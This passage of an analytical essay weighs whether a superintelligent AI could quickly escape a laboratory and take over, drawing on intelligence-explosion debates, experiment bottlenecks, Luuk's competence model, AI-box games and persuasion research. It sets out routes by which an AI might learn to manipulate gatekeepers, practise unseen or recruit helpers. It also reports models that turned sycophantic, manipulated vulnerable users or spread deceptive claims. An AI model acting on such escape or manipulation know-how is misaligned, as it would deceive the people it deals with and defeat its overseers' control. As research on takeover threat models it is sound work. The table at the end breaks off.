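Chollet also points to bodies and upbringing. A human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to use eight arms, and children who grow up without human company do not acquire language later. Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience to turn general ability into a particular skill. But it could need three days of experience instead of three decades, and Chollet's examples don't show how much is necessary.

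Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, which overtook all human Go players after three days of playing against itself. *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay, replies that the real world doesn't offer the virtually unlimited data that self-play does. Even the Moon landing, Yudkowsky's favourite example of human generality, came after astronauts had trained exhaustively in simulators and engineers had spent a large budget on rockets that failed. An AI attempting something as new as taking over the world would likewise have to learn by "trying and conspicuously failing", which is a serious difficulty for a plan that depends on secrecy.

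If intelligence decided who gained power, Chollet continues, people with extremely high IQs would already have taken over the world. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees that intelligence alone has rarely given anyone great influence. Yudkowsky replies that humans are too alike for the comparison to prove anything. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, and studying the cleverest chimpanzee could not have shown that humans would never walk on the Moon. This is a good reply to Chollet's claim of an upper limit, but it doesn't estimate what a much better brain could do.

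Yudkowsky guesses that AI might progress 50 times faster if its researchers thought a thousand times faster than normal and had computers, but could not run new physics or biology experiments. (Tadepalli's formula gives about 45.) On this guess, limits outside the researchers' own thinking would remove 95 per cent of their speed advantage, even in a field where most experiments run on computers.

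Chollet thinks science has advanced at a roughly constant rate because each improvement exposes another bottleneck. In a later interview, *François Chollet* (AI Podcast Clips), he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real, but said that changing one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Barak thinks progress has been accelerating because science keeps producing better tools for doing science. Yudkowsky broadly accepts Chollet's description of recent decades, but blames the lack of acceleration on human bureaucracy, which a single AI would not have. He adds that the world economy has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks. This history doesn't show how much reasoning could achieve without experiments, because science and the economy grew by using both.

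In his reply, Yudkowsky shows that Chollet has not proved an intelligence explosion impossible. He says he is not trying to make the whole case for one, and he leaves open how much experience an AI would need.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky argued in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that highly intelligent minds might need very little evidence to work out physical laws. The story is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to change, one every second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. Over about seven weeks, the changes form a message of 4,194,304 bits. People work out that it is a kind of picture and spend ten years developing theories about it, until a second picture arrives. They conclude that both pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space and start to deduce the physics of that space.

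The senders are slow and not very intelligent. Humanity learns their psychology, persuades them to grant internet access, solves their equivalent of protein folding and pays a stranger to mix some vials, much as the AI does in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. Humanity gets from first contact to molecular machines in three alien days, or half a billion years of human time.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of using sensory data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. The theoretical limit on how much can be learned from data is high. On average, one bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty ideal bits could single out one hypothesis from a million, and an ordinary photograph contains millions of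 bits.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by the computational physicist who blogs as titotal, objects that most of those bits would be useless. Once twenty frames have shown that the apple falls with constant acceleration, the next frame adds almost nothing. The video also can't show that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10^-12 newtons, which would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in the 1790s, but only with a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. The article ends by revealing that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by software that contains no theory of gravity.

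Yudkowsky and titotal are partly discussing different claims. Yudkowsky says that general relativity would be one hypothesis among others, and titotal says that nothing in the pictures would make it a likely one. Both can be right, but an AI trying to build something needs to know which hypothesis is true. Even in the story, two theories remained after years of work by the best minds on the planet, and the first 128 bits of the second picture were enough to decide between them.

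A real laboratory AI would start with far more than three frames, as titotal acknowledges, because it could learn from textbooks and scientific papers. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that such an AI could infer a great deal from little evidence, or even from reasoning alone, so withholding information would be an unreliable way to keep it weak. Protein folding gives this view some support. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements by finding patterns in existing data. But that data consisted of more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, and no such collection exists for an entirely new kind of molecular machine.

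### Ways round a slow experiment

Believers in a fast takeoff accept that some waiting for experiments is unavoidable. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, illustrates this with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse shortens the trip to 72 minutes, only 2.5 times as fast overall, and even an infinitely fast car couldn't shorten it to less than the hour spent in the shop.

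Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a fast thinker would find ways to shorten that hour too. It could run many quick, unreliable tests at once, or combine several tests and separate the results by reasoning. It might order a single bacterium that responds to radio signals, then direct it at machine speed instead of sending repeated requests to human technicians. It could also skip a test by building something that works whatever the answer is. Their example is GPS satellites, whose designers made the clocks able to run with or without Einstein's corrections.

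These methods would help, but they have drawbacks. The bacterium is a new invention, and somebody would first have to get it working in a laboratory. Building for every outcome soon becomes unmanageable. With ten possible answers to each of three questions, the device has to work in 1,000 cases. Space probes, another of their examples, often work the first time because engineers think hard before launch and because they have spent years testing the parts on the ground. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, after better methods had allowed it to map most of the genome in the last two years. That acceleration is impressive, but it came after more than a decade of laboratory work.

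General relativity is a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares. Astronomers first confirmed one of its new predictions, the bending of starlight by the sun, during an eclipse in 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers had no need to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. Einstein's correction of his own prediction also supports them. In 1911 he predicted only half the correct bending, and in 1915 he found the right figure through more theoretical work, before anyone had measured it. But Mercury's orbit was useful as evidence only because astronomers had observed it for centuries.

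### Luuk's model

Hendrik Luuk, a scientist at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, has tried to calculate how much intelligence can speed up discovery. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, treats intelligence, knowledge and control as separate factors. Intelligence is skill at choosing hypotheses that turn out to be right, when the available knowledge and compute are the same. Knowledge is the set of relevant facts a system can use, and control is the set of actions it is able to carry out. Each gets a score from 0 to 1:

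competence = intelligence × knowledge × control + knowledge × control + control

The second term covers following known procedures, which takes little intelligence, and the third covers authority alone. Suppose an AI has perfect intelligence, a tenth of the knowledge it needs and half the possible control. Its competence is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.6. If its intelligence falls to a tenth, its competence falls only to 0.555. Control dominates because Luuk built the formula that way, and he built it as a method of accounting, not a measurement of real systems.

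Luuk shows why knowledge matters so much by asking why Archimedes did not discover relativity. Archimedes was probably as gifted as Einstein, but he had no algebraic notation, no calculus, no detailed records of the planets and no experiments on the speed of light. Only the records and experiments required observation. Mathematicians developed the notation and calculus by thinking, and a very fast AI would have plenty of time to think.

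Luuk then divides a fast catastrophe into six conditions, where "quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks and "slowly" means over months or years:

- **T1:** A superintelligent AI exists.
- **T2:** It already has the critical knowledge (T2a), or it does not (T2b).
- **T3:** If it does not, it acquires that knowledge quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- **T4:** It turns knowledge into decisive control quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
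- **T5:** Enough knowledge and control together make it capable of catastrophe.
- **T6:** It misuses that capability quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c).

A fast catastrophe follows if T1, T4a, T5 and T6a all hold, along with either T2a or T3a. The argument assumes superintelligence, so it does not address whether an intelligence explosion could happen. Luuk mainly disputes T3a, arguing that important physical experiments take months or years. If the AI already knows enough, T3 does not matter, and the outcome depends on how quickly the AI can gain control.

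Luuk gives a similar answer to Bostrom. Reasoning may come first, but a prediction becomes knowledge only when an experiment confirms it, as with the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012. An AI would not need a standard this strict, because it could act on a prediction that is probably right, provided a mistake would not ruin its plan.

For T3, Luuk imagines an agent choosing which hypothesis to test next. A share *r* of the available hypotheses would lead to progress. (This *r* is unrelated to the returns parameter used for AI research.) With probability *b*, the agent picks the best hypothesis, and otherwise it picks one at random, which succeeds with probability *r*. Each test therefore succeeds with probability *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. Dividing a better agent's chance by a worse one's gives the speed-up:

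M = [b_high + (1 − b_high)r] ÷ [b_low + (1 − b_low)r]

Luuk sets *b* at 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary agent. If half of all hypotheses are productive (*r* = 0.5), the superintelligence is only about 1.7 times as fast, because guessing works well enough. If one in twenty is productive (*r* = 0.05), it is 6.2 times as fast. As *r* approaches zero, the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 9, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1.

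Progress can still be slow even with a large speed-up. When one hypothesis in twenty is productive, the ordinary agent needs about 6.9 tests for each success and the superintelligence about 1.1. If each test takes a month, a success takes the ordinary agent about seven months and the superintelligence about five weeks.

Luuk tested the idea in 3,000 simulated runs. In each run, an agent faces 100 real hypotheses and many others that yield no discovery. It cannot test some of the real ones until it has confirmed others. It tests hypotheses one at a time until it has made every discovery it can. The agent already knows 70 per cent of the real hypotheses in the first two of the six scenarios and 10 per cent in the other four. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. Two scenarios add ten chokepoints, where authorisation makes a test take 20 times as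 long in the digital scenario and 5 times as long in the physical one.

| Scenario | Useless hypotheses added per real one | Time, ordinary agent (*b* = 0.1) | Time, superintelligence (*b* = 0.9) | Time, perfect chooser (*b* = 1) | Speed-up, superintelligence over ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
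| Digital | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with chokepoints | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical with chokepoints | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

The first two rows differ only in the number of useless hypotheses. Adding them quadruples the ordinary agent's time but barely affects the superintelligence, which mostly avoids them. Luuk sees a dilemma here for believers in a fast takeoff, because intelligence gives a large advantage only when good hypotheses are hard to find, and in the physical world such problems usually also require slow tests.

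### Where the limits come from

The ceiling is ninefold because Luuk assigned the ordinary agent a baseline of 0.1. Luuk also tried baselines of 0.009 and 0.0009, which raise the ceiling to 100 and 1,000, and the superintelligence then finished up to 55 and 82 times sooner, respectively. Nobody has measured the right value for human scientists, and it probably varies by problem. A researcher who picks the best experiment one time in ten on a routine question may do so one time in a thousand on a very hard one. The formula's ceiling does not depend on difficulty because the formula holds the baseline, *b*, fixed as the problem gets harder.

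The gap between the physical and digital domains also comes mostly from an assumption in the simulation. Luuk made physical tests 100 times as slow as digital ones, and the perfect chooser takes 96 times as long in the physical domain (902 units of time, compared with 9.4). It performs about nine tests in a row in both domains. Nine tests would take 27 days with the three-day turnaround of Yudkowsky's DNA laboratories, or nine months if each took a month. How long a real project would take depends on how many tests have to follow one another and how long each one lasts, and we cannot learn either number from the simulation.

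A better reasoner might also design better tests, whereas Luuk's agents can only choose among tests of a fixed kind. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds works. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, but testing mixtures can reduce that to ten. Each compound is given its own ten-digit binary number. The first test uses a mixture of all the compounds whose first digit is 1, the second a mixture of those whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results give the digits of the working compound's number, with 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one. All ten mixtures can be tested at the same time, so the search takes a single round. This method requires that the compounds don't interfere with one another, but nobody has to predict which one will work.

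Luuk replies that richer tests would save little, because the perfect chooser already wastes almost no tests. That is true, but the perfect chooser still confirms only one hypothesis at a time. An agent that could confirm several independent hypotheses in the same round would finish sooner than the simulation allows. Luuk also concedes that better instruments could make later experiments much faster, and that the simulation leaves this out.

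Luuk finds that chokepoints are especially effective against a superintelligence, but this depends on measuring the delay in relative terms. In the digital domain, chokepoints make the superintelligence take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. The absolute delay is smaller for the superintelligence, at 41 units compared with 56 for the ordinary agent, and the superintelligence still finishes far ahead.

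The model's most important omission, which Luuk acknowledges, is that it has no way for an agent to gain knowledge by reasoning alone. It therefore can't be used to work out how far reasoning could replace experiments. But it does make clear that believers in a fast takeoff have to show, for a given plan, that the unavoidable tests are few enough or quick enough to fit into the time available.

### A proof and a protein

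In mathematics, an AI can get reliable feedback from a computer alone. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is about a century of agent time in total. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, so it is unclear whether the agents started from a human idea. Either way, a computer could check the proof, and no one had to build or measure anything.

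Luuk accepts mathematics as an exception but notes that a theorem gives no physical control until somebody uses it to build something. Software is a more worrying exception, because a working attack on a computer system can be useful immediately. An AI with its own copy of a program can test it for flaws thousands of times an hour without anyone noticing. It has less freedom with someone else's live system, where a failed attempt may raise an alarm. Practising on people is slower still, and they remember failed attempts.

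Protein design is much closer to what the 2008 scenario requires. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models designed new proteins to bind to five targets, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). That is a remarkable result for a general-purpose model, but only laboratory tests could show which designs worked.

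A success rate of 11 per cent matters less if the AI can order many designs at once. If each design has an independent 11 per cent chance of binding its target, a batch of 20 has a 90 per cent chance of containing at least one that binds. With ten different targets and 40 designs for each, a single round of 400 tests would have a 91 per cent chance of finding a binder for every target. In practice, the designs for a difficult target may all fail for the same reason, which would make the odds worse.

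Besides binding, the parts of a molecular machine have to assemble, move and keep working together. The AI can't test the assembly until it knows which parts work, so it needs at least one more round of experiments. The AI in Yudkowsky's story has time for two orders in its week. If it uses the first to find parts that bind, the second has to produce a complete, working machine.

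## How an AI would learn to influence people

In every version of the scenario, the AI has to persuade people while it has few other resources. It can check a proof or a program on its own computers, but it can only learn whether an argument convinces a person by trying it on that person or on something that reacts the same way.

### Predicting people and changing their minds

Learning to predict text teaches language models a great deal about people, including what they believe and how they argue. But changing someone's mind requires knowing what would happen if the AI said one thing instead of another. Statisticians distinguish prediction from estimating the effects of an intervention like this, and records that are excellent for prediction can mislead about those effects.

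Suppose a charity writes to 100 regular supporters and 100 strangers. It sends a warm, personal letter to 80 of the supporters and 20 of the strangers, and a plain letter to everyone else. Half of the supporters and a tenth of the strangers give money, whichever letter they get. Of the 100 people who get the warm letter, 42 give, compared with 18 of the 100 who get the plain one. Someone studying these records could predict donations quite well from the type of letter, but would be wrong to conclude that warm letters raise more money. If the charity had assigned the letters at random, about 30 people in each group would have given.

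Text also contains better evidence, including thousands of published experiments that used random assignment, sales manuals, and people's own accounts of what changed their minds. On r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit, users publicly mark the comments that persuaded them. So a model can learn something about what causes people to change their minds by reading, but how far reading can replace practice is disputed.

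### Why practice on people is hard to get

Sceptics on internet forums argue that today's AI gets almost no practice at influencing people and seeing the result. A developer who wanted to train this skill would have to hire huge numbers of people for the AI to practise on, or find a cheap substitute that works. If both are difficult, even a very advanced AI might have poor social skills, and a laboratory AI would be unlikely to quickly become skilled at manipulating people.

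Part of the difficulty is that people's opinions shift for many reasons, which hides the effect of any one technique. Suppose an AI is testing whether one way of arguing moves people one point further than another on a 100-point scale, and that individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. By a standard calculation, it would need about 12,600 conversations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At nine minutes each, they would take nearly 1,900 hours of people's time. A ten-point difference would need only about 126 conversations, so an AI could find big improvements quickly but would need far more conversations to find small ones.

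At £12 an hour, the larger test would cost about £23,000, which a leading AI company could easily afford, and thousands of people could take part at once. The cost is a serious obstacle only to an AI acting without its developer's help.

Such an AI also risks being caught. If each failed attempt had a one in twenty chance of being reported, the AI would have only an 8 per cent chance of getting through fifty failures unreported. Children learn in much easier conditions, because adults forgive their social mistakes for years, yet very few become skilled politicians.

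People also learn from attempts to influence them. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on LessWrong, recounts an objection from the author's friend that people and societies adapt to new tricks, whereas an operating system can be fine one minute and hacked the next. There is some evidence for this. In a study quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2025), people paired with an AI persuader "became progressively less persuaded as the experiment unfolded", perhaps because they had started to recognise its style.

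Proponents of the scenario reply that an AI could practise anonymously in many places on the internet, where failure would have no consequences for it. The internet's archives also hold a huge number of real conversations, many with comments from the participants on what went wrong. Almost any AI has access to these archives, but it would need an internet connection to practise anonymously, and in some versions of the scenario the AI is still trying to get one.

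### What general ability gives, and what practice adds

Bostrom expected an AI that improved itself to gain social skill as a result. A commenter on the LessWrong post doubts that this would happen early, arguing that evolution selected strongly for persuasion in humans but hardly at all for mathematical ability, so AI should surpass people at mathematics first. The commenter admits that language models already persuade rather well. According to Import AI (2026), they now persuade better than expert humans in text conversations.

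*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on where an AI's ability to persuade comes from. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final opinion between people whom the AI had tried to persuade and a control group.

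Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 1.6 points more persuasion, and with 1.8 points more among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way, on 100,000 ordinary conversations. These open models had not been trained to persuade, so this is good evidence that general ability carries over to social skill. But at 1.6 points for each tenfold increase, raising a ten-point effect to twenty would take about two million times the compute. Better algorithms could replace some of that compute, and nobody knows whether the trend would hold over so large an increase.

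The team then used 56,283 conversations with real people to train a reward model, a second AI that predicts how much each possible reply will change the person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the open models, about as much as training them with nearly twenty times the compute. A small model that can run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Training the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations had no reliable effect.

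The reward model helped the strongest commercial models much less, adding only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write such similar replies that the reward model had little to choose from. If so, a better method might gain more. Alternatively, the models may have had little left to learn.

Instructions mattered about as much as the reward model did. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from persuasion research, moral reframing (presenting an argument in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a method campaigners use in long personal conversations), did worse than the simple instruction. The researchers learned this by testing the techniques on people, whereas an AI that had only read the literature might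 have chosen either one.

Personal information about the listener added 0.4 points on average, and never more than one. This gives little support to the idea of an AI that works out each person's hidden motives, at least in a short conversation about politics.

Most of the gains in persuasiveness came with a loss of accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which is thought to be the same size, but the share of its claims that checkers rated accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not published what it changed. When the newer version was told to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and its accuracy dropped from 78 to 62 per cent. Combining the most persuasive conditions gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, with almost 30 per cent of the claims inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be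 a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

The reward model learned from feedback that was easy to collect, the opinions people reported minutes later. Only 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect on opinions remained after a month. An AI trying to escape would need someone to act, perhaps against their employer's rules, and it probably could not find 56,000 recorded attempts to persuade an engineer to connect a computer to the internet.

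In a smaller study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a model after each of three training stages. They started with an open model with 8 billion parameters, already altered to refuse fewer requests. They trained it first on conspiracy websites until it would write whatever they asked, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had changed people's minds more than the other. 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, from one of these three versions, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source.

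Readers' attitudes shifted by 0.10 on the study's scale after the conspiracy stage and by 0.18 after the persuasive arguments. The final stage made no significant difference, with a shift of 0.19. GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text, with a shift of about 0.06 for each, which is odd given how well similar models have done elsewhere.

In this study, imitation worked and learning from comparisons failed, the reverse of the results in the Levers experiments. The models' starting points may explain some of the difference. This model had just been trained on conspiracy websites, so it had plenty to gain from good examples. Some of its improvement may be recovery from that training, since nobody in the study read texts the model wrote before it. The last stage also reused the data from the stage before. The study was not preregistered and measured attitudes only once after each text, so it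 is much weaker evidence than the Levers experiments.

It does show how a project could learn from other people's attempts at persuasion. The persuasive arguments came from a public Anthropic dataset, which records how strongly people agreed with a claim before and after reading each argument.

### Practising on simulated people

Another commenter on the LessWrong post points out that an AI able to simulate a person faithfully could test many arguments on the simulation and keep the ones that worked. It could then practise at machine speed without anybody noticing.

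Researchers have already trained language models to persuade in this way. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a small model that learned to persuade one larger model through reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). It also became better at persuading models that were not used in its training, so it had learned more than that one model's weaknesses. It was still less persuasive than much larger models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer with a newer method. But all of these listeners are language models trained on similar text, and a trick that works on all of them may not work on people.

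The best evidence that simulated people resemble real ones comes from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 to answer as representative Americans would in 70 survey experiments, and compared the answers with the real results. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as good as that of human forecasters. According to the published version, GPT-4's training data ended before many of the experiments came out, so it could not have memorised those results. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the results of 276 real-world experiments with 78 per cent accuracy, but the predictions were less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

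These results matter because predictions that correlate well with real effects are enough to make searching worthwhile. Suppose an AI tests 1,000 messages on simulated people and picks the best. If the effects follow a bell curve, that message's predicted effect will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. Its real advantage will on average be that figure multiplied by the correlation, which gives 2.8 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.85 but only 0.3 for a correlation of 0.1. However, the 0.85 came from comparing effects across many different experiments, and telling apart a thousand versions of one message is probably much harder.

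Simulations of individuals do worse. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), Pohl, Mehta and colleagues asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shoot-outs and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then played each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality and starting opinion. Five of the six showed no overall bias in either direction, but the models changed their opinions more often than people did, and by smaller amounts. All six failed when they had to guess the participants' starting opinions.

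The models also ranked the comments by how convincing they were, but their rankings had almost no correlation with the participants' (between −0.04 and 0.02). An AI that relied on such rankings to choose an argument for a particular person would do about as well as if it chose at random. Part of the reason may be that the participants disagreed so much with one another, which left little that any model could predict from a short profile. A gatekeeper whom the AI had talked to every day for months would be easier to model.

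Simulated audiences can also respond to messages that have no effect on real people. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026), a language model replaced the emotive words in headlines from a liberal news channel to make conservatives trust them more. Simulated conservatives responded to the change in all six models tested, but real conservatives did not. An AI that practised only on the simulations would have wrongly concluded that the technique worked. A more thorough rewrite did succeed with real readers, but three of the models wrongly predicted that it would put liberals off.

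Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tried to build a more realistic simulated listener in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They recorded people's opinions after every message from an AI persuader and found that about half barely changed, while the rest shifted early and then moved partway back. Their simulated listener has a network of linked beliefs, each with a probability, and every argument changes the probabilities of the beliefs it concerns. It scored 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for an ordinary language model playing the part. The judge was also a language model, so the score may be a better measure of what looks human than of what persuades humans. The choice of listener also changed which persuader did best, which is a problem for anyone who trains a persuader against a single simulation.

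Training on real data makes the simulations more accurate. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 past experiments, all openly available. In studies the models had not seen, the best model's predictions matched the spread of people's answers 36 per cent better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a simulator to write replies that a judge cannot distinguish from a real user's, given that user's history. A company with a popular chatbot has far more such histories than an outside project could collect.

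### Approval from millions of users

Chatbot companies can also train their models directly on feedback from users, as OpenAI did in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding this behaviour in check. It also thought users' ratings had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them.

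OpenAI had not intended to build a model that flattered people. The results of the company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The release was complete on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and the company began to restore the old version on Monday.

This episode supports both sides. Training on approval taught a model to influence people's feelings, though nobody intended it, and the checks before release missed it. But the behaviour was so crude that it lasted only days in public. Approval is also a poor measure of persuasion, because the easiest way to get a thumbs-up is to tell people what they already think. An AI learning to change people's minds would need to know what they believed or did afterwards.

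An AI that manipulated only some people might go undetected for longer. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everybody else. A test of such a model on ten ordinary users would reveal nothing wrong. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, rewarded models for winning over simulated customers and voters. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, although the models had been told to stay truthful. Both studies used simulated people, who may be easier to fool than real ones.

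Real users can provide a very large amount of feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. If one in a thousand rated a single reply each week, the daily ratings would outnumber the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues used for their reward model.

### What a closed laboratory has to learn from

| Source of feedback | Closed laboratory project | Company with a released product |
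|---|---|---|
| Written records and published experiments | Yes | Yes |
| Other AIs and simulated people | Yes, as far as its chips allow | Yes, and it can correct them against real users |
| Paid volunteers | Only if the developers arrange it | Yes |
| Its own staff | Yes, but they are few and may notice | Yes |
| Users' ratings | No | Yes, in the millions |
| What users do later | No | Yes, if they return or mention it |

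A new model inside a large company may have no users of its own, but its developer can train it on conversations and ratings from earlier models' users. It would then begin with far more experience of people than a small project's AI.

The small project's AI would have to learn mainly from reading and simulation. The Levers experiments suggest that these could make it a good general persuader, but it would learn little about which argument would work on one particular gatekeeper. If it could send email, it might compensate by contacting many people. If one stranger in a thousand agreed to help, 3,000 messages would give it a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one helper, but almost 3,000 other people would also have received a strange request.

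## What AI persuasion achieves in conversation

For about twenty years, the best-known evidence that an AI could talk its way out of a laboratory came from a role-playing game. Researchers have since measured AI persuasion directly in experiments with thousands of people.

### The AI-box games

In March 2002 Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and able to communicate only by text. Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper, the person who could release it. They talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours. Yudkowsky had promised to pay Russell $10 if the AI was still confined at the end, but Russell let it out. David McFadzean did the same in July, with $20 at stake. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who favoured confining a superhuman AI and could not imagine what it might say to change their minds.

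After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a set of rules. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI's player can't offer real money, and the gatekeeper has to release the AI deliberately, so a verbal trick doesn't count. Within the fiction, though, the AI's player decides how every test turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can say it has supplied one, and both players have to treat it as real.

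Neither player may reveal anything except the result. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy because sceptics would otherwise read the transcript and say they would never have fallen for it. He is probably right, but the secrecy also means nobody can check what persuaded the gatekeepers. They may have heard an argument that would work on a real engineer. They may also have accepted, for the sake of the story, that the AI was friendly, or have wanted to help publicise the danger. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

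He later played three more games with thousands of dollars at stake. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. The gatekeeper in the game he won had started out curious about his methods and indifferent to the money, and still favoured confining AI afterwards. Another player has reported three wins and three losses. With so few games, the losses could be chance, but they suggest that gatekeepers hold out better when they have something to lose.

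Having a human play the AI makes persuasion too hard in some ways and too easy in others. A superintelligence might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky, and it could hand over a real cure. But a gatekeeper in a game knows that nothing dangerous will get out, and stands to lose $10 rather than a career. The rules also let one gatekeeper release the AI, while a careful laboratory might divide that authority among several people.

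Defenders of the games reply that the AI doesn't need to win often. If each conversation had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred conversations would give it a 63 per cent chance of getting out. This is a reasonable point about security, but it assumes the AI gets a hundred conversations, and a laboratory that took the first attempt seriously might not allow any more.

### AI against expert persuaders

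Far better evidence comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They published their plans in advance and ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, as in the Levers experiments, participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a typed conversation, this time about one of ten UK policy proposals. Conversations with a persuader typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

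The AI persuaders were leading commercial models instructed to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in the Levers experiments. They faced four groups of human opponents. The first were ordinary members of the public. For the second, the researchers held a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth. The third were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best. The fourth were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in the last three groups won up to £1,000.

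| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
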